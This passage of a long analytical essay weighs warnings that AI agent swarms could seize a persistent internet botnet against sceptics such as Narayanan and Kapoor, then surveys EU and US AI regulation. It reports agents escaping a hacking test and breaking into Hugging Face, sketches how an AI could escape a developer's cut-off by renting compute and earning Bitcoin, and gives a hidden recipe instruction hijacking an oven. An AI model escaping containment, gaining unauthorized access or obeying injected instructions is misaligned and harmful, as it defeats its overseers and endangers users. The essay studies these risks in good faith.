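Dhamani's main objection is that the internet consists of many unlike networks and technologies, so no single attack could capture all of it. How much protection that gives depends on how many flaws the attacker has. If each flaw gives control of a random share $q$ of all connected devices, then $k$ unrelated flaws together give control of a share

$$C = 1 - (1-q)^k.$$

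If each flaw worked on a random 2% of devices, an attacker with one flaw would be a nuisance, but an attacker with 50 would capture 64% of devices, and one with about 150 would capture 95%. Variety among devices is a good defence as long as useful flaws take people months to find, but it weakens as AI makes them easier to find.

The formula overestimates how many devices an attacker could take over. Very few flaws would work on 2% of all devices, and different flaws often miss the same devices. An outsider also can't contact some connected devices. Taking over every device therefore looks out of reach, but a botnet several times the size of Aisuru looks possible.

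Rahul Madduluri, of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that agents would only have to compromise a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. Those machines were less than 1% of the world's Windows computers, but they belonged to organisations that many people depended on. An insurance analytics firm estimated the direct loss to the largest American companies at about $5 billion. Amodei's figure is at least 20 times that, but a deliberate attacker would also try to prevent the recovery, whereas CrowdStrike tried to speed it up.

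### Keeping control while people make repairs

The word "persistent" makes the claim much stronger. Whether a botnet lasts depends on how fast it spreads and how fast people clean the infected devices. The simplest model of an infection that can return predicts that it settles at a share

$$i^* = 1 - \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

of the vulnerable devices. Here $\beta$ is the number of others that one infected device would infect per day if all the rest were clean, and $\gamma$ is the rate at which people clean infected devices. If $\gamma$ is larger than $\beta$, the infection dies out. Mirai's early doubling time of 76 minutes corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 13. To get rid of it by cleaning alone, owners would have had to clean each device within about two hours of infection, on average.

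Fixing the underlying flaw works far better because it stops the same infection from returning. An attacker who keeps finding new flaws could still reinfect the device, so persistence depends on whether the attacker finds flaws faster than defenders fix them.

Sceptics point out that defenders have the same tools. Anthropic started Project Glasswing to give defenders the benefit of Mythos Preview, and it argued that AI should also help people write software with fewer flaws. Defenders have an advantage because one good repair can protect everyone who installs it. But somebody has to write the repair and get it onto the device, and AI has sped up those steps less. When Anthropic reported on Mythos Preview in April, over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. The model had found them only weeks earlier, so the share should have fallen since. The company expects the firmware repair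 to take months to reach some servers. Ortutay notes that patching can take years for schools, hospitals and water systems.

A browser like Chrome usually updates itself within days, but the maker of an off-brand television may never issue an update. The tools available to both attackers and defenders therefore help defenders most with maintained software, and least with the cheap devices that the sceptic cites as proof that computers are harmless.

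John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that fears of a takeover would be more realistic if a model could copy itself onto other systems, but that the current smart versions need massive data centres just to run. He is right that a hijacked thermostat could not host such a model, but it could still be part of a botnet. Each device in the Mirai botnet ran one small program, and a model running elsewhere could direct millions of programs like that.

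Thickstun's point counts against the idea that nobody could switch the attacker off. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Sabin that criminals can run a traditional botnet cheaply, whereas an AI swarm needs models and computing power. A company whose model the attackers use can notice and cut them off, and attackers who run an open model have to pay for the computing. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". If someone cut the model off, the infected devices would stay infected, but nobody would be finding new flaws for the botnet to use. That would leave an ordinary botnet, which people know how to fight, though slowly.

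Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, described to Ortutay how a system might escape that constraint. It could rent hardware from a cloud company or use someone's hardware without their knowledge, and get money such as Bitcoin to keep going. The cost would not necessarily stop it. At an assumed $3 an hour each, a thousand H100s would cost about $26 million a year, which a government or a successful ransomware gang could afford. Running such an operation for months without a supplier or a bank noticing would be harder. The July agents did not do what Aguirre described.

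Greg Notch, of the security company Expel, dismissed the malicious swarm as "far-fetched" and complained to Sabin that people can invent endless plots if they don't have to show how the concept would become reality. The complaint is fair, because the essay has only one sentence on the takeover and doesn't explain how it would work. Jack Nelson, of the software company Ivanti, answered that a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous", since thousands of agents making good enough decisions at machine speed could cause real disruption. He is probably right, but causing disruption is much less than taking over the internet, which is what Amodei warned about.

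### Sceptics in the autumn of 2026

Amodei's essay appeared during an argument about a bigger danger, human extinction. Earlier that week Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes his warning of "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and reports that his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. Much of the scepticism that followed was about extinction and applies less well to a botnet.

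Two days before Amodei's essay appeared, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that nobody knows how to build superintelligent AI, or whether it is possible, and that making language models bigger won't be nearly enough. He dismissed the idea that models will improve themselves into superintelligence as a trope from the 1960s. He compared OpenAI's July test to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one would avoid crashing long enough to win a contest. He wrote that the harm to expect from such conduct is "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

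Amodei's claim doesn't depend on superintelligence, and a giant botnet would be cyber mayhem, so Newport could accept most of the claim and still reject Hubinger's estimate. Newport and Amodei disagree more about speed. Amodei's date depends on AI already doing enough of the work of building better AI to keep progress accelerating. If Newport is right about self-improvement, the swarm could come years later than Amodei fears.

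Carl Franzen, the VentureBeat journalist who had reported on the essay, then argued in an opinion piece, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence, and that people would have other powerful AIs to defend them. He worries more about people using AI to hurt other people. His claim about values is doubtful, since intelligence and kindness don't reliably go together even in humans. His point about misuse is much stronger. Misuse also makes the botnet more likely, because a swarm that follows a criminal's orders doesn't have to be misaligned. Sabin reports that researchers at Google and Anthropic had just described government-backed and criminal hackers using swarms of agents to automate attacks. Aguirre raised a similar concern with Ortutay about ransomware and hostile governments.

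Other critics focused on who was giving the warning. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October article in Prospect, Philip Ball argued that the AI industry has imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. He thinks companies have encouraged a myth of brilliant men whose creations are beyond ordinary understanding, and that journalists defer to them because they build the technology. He wants critics to challenge this framing more than the probabilities. He has a point about deference, as few interviewers asked where Hubinger's 10% came from. But his own history of the idea includes Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom was selling AI. His argument also does little to help judge the botnet threat, because the number of unpatched cameras doesn't depend on who gives the warning.

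In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, David Karpf (2026), a critic of the technology industry, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition can make the harms worse, but noted that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Karpf concluded that nobody can rely on the industry to restrain itself. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) accepted that the call to slow down may be sincere, but observed that extra time would also be strategically useful to the leading companies.

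These are good reasons to distrust Amodei's remedy and some reason to distrust his date, which outsiders can't check. They are weaker reasons to doubt the flaws, because outsiders can check those. TechSpot's *Anthropic CEO warns AI botnet swarms could soon take over the internet* reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both backed the call for a slowdown. Their support shows that Anthropic's competitors share the worry, but they sell AI too. Aguirre doesn't sell AI, though his institute campaigns for restrictions on it.

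### Since September, and what would test the warning

Nobody had taken over the internet by early December 2026. That is only weak evidence against Amodei's warning, because the earliest date in his range was still three months away.

Anthropic's models kept finding serious flaws in October and November. But Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported that the company's newest security model was better at finding flaws and less likely to break out of its test environment. If that holds outside controlled tests, capability is rising while misalignment falls, and that model would no longer meet the condition in Amodei's warning. The finding would not cover other companies' models or people who misuse them.

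Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued for a law on frontier AI that would require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast AI may be used to improve AI. He did not repeat the warning's date. He still opposes a pause, because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from AI, and believes that companies can build it safely. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have access much like an employee's, as he promised in September. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported at the end of November that the company had also delayed some training. The delay is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, because a company gives something up when it delays training.

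Amodei's warning can mostly be tested, despite Andreessen's complaint that fears about AI can't be. Amodei wrote "could be capable", so a 2027 without a takeover wouldn't refute him, and the capability would have to be measured directly. Evaluators could build an isolated network of thousands of real routers, cameras, televisions and office computers from many manufacturers, release a swarm on it, and have a team of defenders make repairs as quickly as ordinary owners do. If the swarm captured most of the devices and still held them a month later, that would be strong evidence for the warning. If the best models of September 2027 captured only a few popular brands and lost them within days, Amodei would have been wrong at least about the date.

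Outside the laboratory, the most worrying discovery would be a capable model running for weeks on hardware that its developer didn't control. A botnet that switched to new flaws by itself whenever defenders fixed the old ones would also support the warning, even if a criminal had started it. If newly discovered flaws were fixed much faster on most devices, that would be evidence against the warning. Anthropic could help measure this by publishing how many of the flaws that Mythos Preview found in April still haven't been fixed, and on which kinds of device.

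## "AI as Normal Technology": the sceptical case from slow adoption

Amodei warns about what a swarm might soon be able to do, but powerful technologies have usually taken decades to change the world after they were first shown to work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, based the most developed sceptical argument about AI on this history. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predicted that AI's large economic and social effects will take decades to arrive, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

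Narayanan and Kapoor's examples of normal technology are electricity and the internet, not toasters. A toaster is only one of the thousands of uses people have found for electricity. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool whose effects depend on people and institutions, rather than something like a separate species with its own plans. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they added that normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable, and that nobody outside "the Silicon Valley bubble" would call their view sceptical.

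### From a new method to a changed economy

The argument starts from the gap between a technology's invention and its widespread use. In an example from a Jotwell review, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool. In a talk with the same title as the essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan split diffusion into two stages and listed what holds back each one.

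| Stage | Example | How people measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | Capable systems are often unreliable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users have to learn what works and what is safe |
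| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Firms, laws and social norms have to change |

A little arithmetic explains why reliability matters so much. If an agent gets each step of a task right with probability $p$ and can't recover from a mistake, its chance of completing $n$ steps is

$$r = p^n.$$

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task only about 36% of the time. To complete 95% of such tasks, it would have to get each step right about 99.7% of the time. Agents that notice and repair their own mistakes do better than this, but compounding errors can make a model that does very well on exam questions a poor unsupervised assistant.

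Some products also have to learn from use, and safety limits how fast they can. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because engineers could put only small numbers of each improved version on the road until it proved safe. Hospitals have good reason to be similarly cautious. One widely sold tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real use.

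Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust the figures usually cited as evidence of rapid adoption. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their guide, OpenAI had offered models that reason at length before answering for almost a year, yet fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users tried one on a given day. People still take years to change how they work, even though companies can now release a new capability to hundreds of millions of them overnight.

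### Power and deployment

Narayanan and Kapoor think the debate pays too much attention to intelligence, and they focus instead on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. This distinction is close to the one between capability and reach, and it leads them to look for safety outside the model. Many limits on what an AI system can do are external to it, such as its permissions, the law, and the need to run experiments in the physical world, and a model doesn't remove these limits by improving its own design.

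On this view, people control an AI system mainly through how they deploy it. They can give it only the access it needs, audit it beforehand and monitor it in use. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to impose these controls for commercial reasons, since a poorly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be worth buying. They also expect that any system will have to work well on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. They apply similar reasoning to misuse, arguing that the best defences against phishing are spam filters, browser warnings and staff training, because a model often lacks the information to determine whether an email it drafts will be used for fraud.

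They favour resilience, which means making society better at withstanding and recovering from harm, whatever its source. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they recommended, among other things, AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic biology. They oppose trying to keep most people from using advanced models. They argue that rivals can match the leading models within months, so one breakthrough in cheap training could defeat such a policy and leave society unprepared.

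This gives the toaster objection some support. If the limits on AI lie outside the model, a very capable model can be as harmless as its surroundings make it, as the one in charge of the snack refrigerator was. Narayanan and Kapoor also reason from past technologies, which is a careful version of the argument from experience. But they think people have to keep working to control AI, which isn't true of toasters, and they expect more and more human jobs to consist of that work. They also take accidents, misuse and arms races seriously. Their case doesn't depend on AI being lifeless or on most computers being mundane, so it doesn't support the arguments from kind or from numbers.

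### The least cautious users

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the rapid-progress scenario *AI 2027*. He objected that Narayanan and Kapoor were looking at the most careful organisations, while the least careful ones determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals might spend years choosing a sepsis tool, but a study had found 76% of doctors using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals having chosen to adopt it.

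Narayanan and Kapoor replied by citing a survey by the American Medical Association. Most doctors used AI, but often to transcribe dictated notes, and the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. These figures don't refute Alexander's general point, because doctors who wanted a second opinion didn't have to wait for a hospital to buy anything, but they do show that widespread use of AI doesn't necessarily mean handing decisions over to it.

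Alexander's better argument is that only three groups have to adopt AI quickly for it to matter enormously: AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company can immediately use a new model to help build the next one, and few regulations restrict this. This could produce recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI speeds up work on its successor. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that faster research wouldn't remove the obstacles outside the laboratory. But they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

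The two sides also disagree about how long control can work. Alexander accepts it for systems close to human ability but thinks it would fail against far more capable ones. He compares blocking spam with facing a hostile intelligence service, where agencies need good passwords but also need to know whether their own staff are loyal. The argument is persuasive if such systems arrive, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard superintelligence, as usually described, as incoherent, so much of the reply concerns a future they don't expect.

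### Forecasts without a track record

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help to find out. They also doubt that anyone can estimate its probability. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they named after the essay, they consider three grounds for trusting a forecast: similar past events, a reliable model of how the event would happen, and the forecaster's record. They argue that none is available for human extinction caused by AI.

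In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an excellent record on other questions) put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, even after they had spent months trying to persuade one another.

A good forecasting record can't settle which of them to believe. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability of an event, and another does too but never gives a figure below 1%. The second might overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a standard scoring rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better.

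Alexander answered that forecasts of nuclear war also vary widely, although Narayanan and Kapoor don't count that risk as speculative. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. He also recalled early March 2020, when some people dismissed the possibility of a global coronavirus pandemic because it still depended on unproven assumptions.

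He is right that a government can't treat an unknown probability as zero. But uncertainty doesn't make the probability high, and the expected harm can't be calculated without that number. Resilience is attractive partly because measures such as better-defended hospitals are worth having at almost any estimate of the risk from AI.

### Chess partners and other critics

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 blog post, accepts much of the case for slow adoption but denies that slow adoption makes AI a normal technology. It argues that slow adoption reflects how institutions behave, and that a change can begin slowly and still be unprecedented.

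The post also disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people working with the help of AI. If every improvement in AI counts as an improvement in the human team, no machine can overtake the team. This definition doesn't account for whether the human still contributes anything. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the chess champion Garry Kasparov promoted contests in which people partnered with computers, and such teams could beat a computer playing alone. By about 2013, according to the post, the human partner no longer improved the team's play.

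Narayanan and Kapoor know this history but think chess is unusual because speed of calculation decides so much of it. They made two predictions that will help test this view: AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

The post describes both predictions as already failing, which is premature. Its evidence on forecasting is a projection that AI will equal the best human forecasters by mid-2027, which would not mean outperforming them. Its main evidence on persuasion is a study in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, usually beat people in online debates, but people lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate. The post also cites suicides and an attempted assassination linked to chatbots, which are alarming but don't show that AI persuades better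 than people do. Still, the forecasting prediction could fail within a year or two, and Narayanan and Kapoor deserve credit for making a prediction that can be proved wrong.

A reviewer at O'Reilly thought the essay only touched on the risks of scale, since AI lets people do more, and do it faster, than ever before. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) objected that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. Both criticisms apply more to the o3 experiment and the July swarm than to a household appliance.

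### What the two camps agreed on

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published in the magazine Asterisk in November 2025, sets out eleven points on which Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the *AI 2027* group. Their joint position is incompatible with the view that AI is like a toaster. The signatories expect AI to be at least as big a deal as the internet. They recommend treating every AI system as possibly misaligned, and giving none of them control of critical systems or enough power to cause a catastrophe.

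Both groups agreed that AI is a normal technology until it becomes "strong AGI", which they defined as AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as top humans but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that strong AGI developed and deployed within a decade would not be normal at all, and Narayanan and Kapoor would then consider their view to have failed.

Some of the shared expectations soon looked outdated. According to the statement, AI wouldn't be able to work on its own for long periods before strong AGI. Six months later, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's report that a team of its agents had built an operating system for $916. They criticised Google for withholding the prompt, the code and the logs, but accepted mounting evidence that agents can work for very long periods on certain kinds of task with little or no help.

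The signatories also expected that AI still would not be able to discover new science independently in early 2029. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, and larger mathematical results followed that autumn. The prediction now looks much too cautious, although mathematics is only one kind of science and proofs don't require laboratory work.

They also all thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. The AI Futures Project has since changed its mind. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

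### Freelance projects and a research group's own work

Evidence on how well AI does real work has changed a lot since the essay appeared. For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete, such as animations, architectural drawings and video games. The average project had taken a person about 29 hours and cost about $630. AI agents received the same brief and files, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would find the result at least as good as the freelancer's.

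In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had succeeded on 41.3%, or about 99, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had each succeeded on about 21%. Within little more than a year, the 2025 result was out of date as evidence that AI couldn't do paid work.

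For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand against what it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

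These results are compatible because they involve different kinds of work. A freelance brief states what the client wants, and the index excludes work that requires discussion with the client or working in a team. Epoch AI's researchers often have to decide for themselves what is worth saying. AI has become much better at the first kind of work, but at the second it is still less useful than benchmarks suggest, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

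Neither test measured adoption. A client who used Fable 5.2 for every project would have to reject more than half of the results, and would first have to work out which ones. The model might not help much with this, since Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. The need to check and reject so much work is a good reason for firms to adopt AI slowly, but that reason would quickly weaken if the success rate reached 90%.

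Economic statistics are better evidence about adoption, and so far they mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor. By May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson had accepted their case on jobs, citing average economic growth and unemployment below 5%. He rejected their case on safety, which is consistent because the two arguments are largely separate. Growth has since picked up. Axios reported in November that the American economy had grown at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, partly because of investment in AI. But building data centres doesn't show that the economy is benefiting from their use, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics put output per hour only 2.1% above its level a year earlier.

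### The companies that build AI

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the result that should worry Narayanan and Kapoor most. With access to internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

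This is evidence about capability and about adoption in one unusual industry. Alexander had predicted that AI companies would quickly start using their own models, and that seems to have happened at Anthropic. It isn't full recursive self-improvement, because people still do part of the research, and Narayanan and Kapoor had expected automation's role to grow gradually. METR's estimate doesn't test their main claim, that faster invention wouldn't bring equally fast effects on society, but it does make the exception in their footnote harder to ignore.

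None of the three results measures power. Being able to draw a building doesn't give an agent permission to build it, and an agent that speeds up research at Anthropic has only the access Anthropic gives it. The July attack on Hugging Face is better evidence of power, because the agents gained access that nobody had granted. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that a system must earn trust before it can do serious damage, which holds if the system waits for permission but not if it breaks in.

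Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in May that attackers can do harm with a new capability long before ordinary organisations adopt it. For misuse, they therefore rely on defenders improving as quickly as attackers do, and they accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. Slow adoption can make this worse, because a hospital that takes five years to buy an AI security tool may face attackers who have used one since the day it came out.

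### Warnings before a disaster

Slow change would at least give people time to notice trouble. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made that case in a 2023 essay in Noema magazine. They accepted for the sake of argument that superintelligent AI is possible, and asked what it would need to wipe out humanity. They wrote that species have driven others extinct by competing for resources, hunting, or changing the environment. They argued that AI can do none of these by itself, because it depends on people for electricity, chips and cables.

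A superintelligent system would need automated mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories to do without people, and somebody would have to build them. It would need autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction to kill people directly, and governments would have to grant that control. People could see the danger growing at each step and intervene. Until those steps were complete, they argued, the system would have every reason to keep humanity alive.

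Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Richards and colleagues were concerned about machines in general. They thought that AI could accidentally cause millions of deaths, for instance as part of a nuclear weapons system, and that a flawed system was more likely to do so than a superintelligent one. They objected only to making extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Their argument closely resembles the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument that Swoboda and colleagues criticised, and it has the same weakness. Companies and governments have strong commercial and military reasons to automate the things on the list, and each step will look like ordinary progress at the time. An AI system's dependence on people is also a poor guarantee that it will behave well later, since a system that planned ahead might cooperate only while it needed them.

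The checkpoints also don't cover smaller disasters. A botnet needs no automated mines, only devices that people have already bought and connected.

Warning signs help only if somebody is looking for them. Richards and colleagues compared extinction by AI with a large asteroid strike, which people rightly treat as a low priority because it is unlikely. Astronomers can say with confidence that a strike is unlikely partly because they have searched the sky and found more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids over a kilometre wide. People also have to agree on what a sign means. Amodei saw the July attack as the beginnings of something much larger, while other experts put it down to careless security.

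Some of the best evidence may never become public. The 2025 joint statement warned that rapid, secret progress could be catastrophic, and called on companies to publish what they learn about capability trends. A year later, Anthropic let METR examine its internal data but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Five days after METR's assessment appeared, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on the models it expected to build, not on anything it had observed in current ones.

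## Three ways to regulate a device: by connection, by use or by capability

Anthropic wrote its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress and decided for itself when it had met it. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have also had to decide which computing systems need special rules, and they have used three tests: whether a product can connect to anything, what people use it for, and how capable it is. None of these tests depends on what the device looks like or whether it could want anything. Legislators can misjudge risks, so these laws don't prove that a danger is real, but to write them legislators had to define what they were worried about.

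### Products that can connect

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to hardware and software whose intended or foreseeable use includes a direct or indirect data connection to a device or network. It covers a toaster that connects to Wi-Fi or only to a phone, but not one that has a chip and no data connection. The Act exempts medical devices and cars, which have their own safety laws, so it wouldn't cover a modern Therac-25 even if the machine were connected to a network.

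The preamble explains that even an unimportant product can give an attacker a way into a network. The manufacturer therefore has to assess the security risks, sell the product with secure settings and no known exploitable flaws, and provide security updates, which normally install automatically unless the owner opts out. It has to keep fixing flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. A refrigerator that people keep for fifteen years should get longer support. The product must also do as little harm as possible to the availability of other devices and networks, so a camera manufacturer has a duty even to people who never bought its cameras. This requirement closely fits the Mirai case.

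Makers of most products can certify them themselves. Routers, security cameras, smart locks and general-purpose home assistants face stricter checks.

Only part of the Act applies so far. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours. The main duties begin on 11 December 2027, with fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Products sold before that date are exempt from the main duties unless someone substantially modifies them, but the reporting duty still covers them. The maker of a hijacked camera from 2020 must therefore report the attack, but the Act doesn't require it to repair the camera.

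### Products with a risky use

The EU's AI Act of 2024 mostly regulates AI by its use. An AI system can count as high-risk if it is a product that European safety law requires an outside body to approve, or a safety component of such a product. It can also count as high-risk if its use is on a list that includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as the National Law Review summarises it. Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, check their training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. If one model ranks job applicants in one product and suggests recipes in another, only the first product is high-risk.

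Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but according to Cooley, a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus came into force six days earlier. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. Data Protection Report (2026) explains that the delay gives a European committee time to publish the standards that set out how companies can comply. Paul, Weiss noted that the European Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were also still a draft when the amendments were settled.

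The Act also bans some uses outright, and the amendments added to the list. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, since 2 December 2026 companies may not sell systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

### Models above a certain size

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. The developer can contest that presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, reduce any systemic risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

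California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher and added a test of the developer's size.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations used in training | More than $10^{25}$ | More than $10^{26}$ | More than $10^{26}$ |
| Developers with the most duties | Any above the threshold | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours |
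| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Position in December 2026 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

California requires large developers to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and to follow it. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models they use internally. Developers that pass the computing threshold but have less revenue have fewer duties. In the text archived by AGORA, the penalties apply only to large developers, so smaller ones face no fine under this law for ignoring their duties.

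When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendments she signed in March, which brought the law close to California's. It still requires more than California's in some respects. According to the text published by the New York State Senate, large developers must file a statement naming their main owners, renew it at least every two years and pay a share of the scheme's running costs. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that registration had opened and that the attorney general was setting up an enforcement unit.

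Both states define a reportable incident narrowly. Three of the four categories require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophe of the size defined in the law. OpenAI's July swarm broke into another company, but nobody has reported deaths, injuries or a billion dollars in damage. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but it excludes deception during a test designed to produce it. Lawyers could dispute whether that category includes agents that escaped from a hacking test, so the clearest warning of 2026 may not have been reportable.

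### One oven under all the rules

Suppose a manufacturer sells a connected electric oven in Europe, California and New York. The oven connects through the manufacturer's server to a frontier model that a large AI company developed and runs. The table shows who would have duties once all the rules apply.

| Rules | Oven manufacturer | Model developer |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Secures the oven, its app and the server, provides updates and reports attacks | None for the remote model |
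| AI Act, by use | Tells owners they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious | None for a recipe assistant |
| AI Act, by capability | None | Tests the model, reduces systemic risks, reports serious incidents and gives the manufacturer technical information |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | None | Publishes a safety plan, assesses catastrophic risks and reports incidents |

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers the manufacturer's server because the oven needs it for one of its functions and the manufacturer is responsible for the server's software. The model is outside the Act because another company designed and developed it independently. The oven doesn't move into the stricter class just because it contains a home assistant.

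The answer changes if the company sells a gas oven and has AI shut off the gas when the flame goes out. The AI is a safety component, and gas ovens need outside approval, so the high-risk rules would apply from August 2028. Most of the duties under those rules would fall on the company, since it sells the oven under its own name. European law usually lets manufacturers certify electric ovens themselves, so an AI safety cut-out in an electric oven might not fall under the high-risk rules, even though it too might be the only thing preventing a fire.

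Suppose a recipe on a website contains a hidden instruction to heat the oven to its maximum at three in the morning. The frontier laws in California and New York do little here, because a burnt kitchen is far too small a loss to count as a catastrophe under them. But the Cyber Resilience Act requires the manufacturer to protect commands from manipulation that the user hasn't authorised. The manufacturer can't repair the AI model, but it can prevent the oven from starting at night unless someone presses a button. It makes sense to give the manufacturer this duty, because it knows what the oven can do.

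Replacing the oven's model with a stronger one counts as a substantial modification if the change affects the oven's compliance with the security requirements or alters its intended purpose. A substantial modification after December 2027 could also bring an older oven under the Act. But the Act has no test for whether the new model is more capable, so a manufacturer could connect the oven to the most capable model available without any new duty, provided that the oven stayed secure and kept the same purpose.

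### Ng's electric motor

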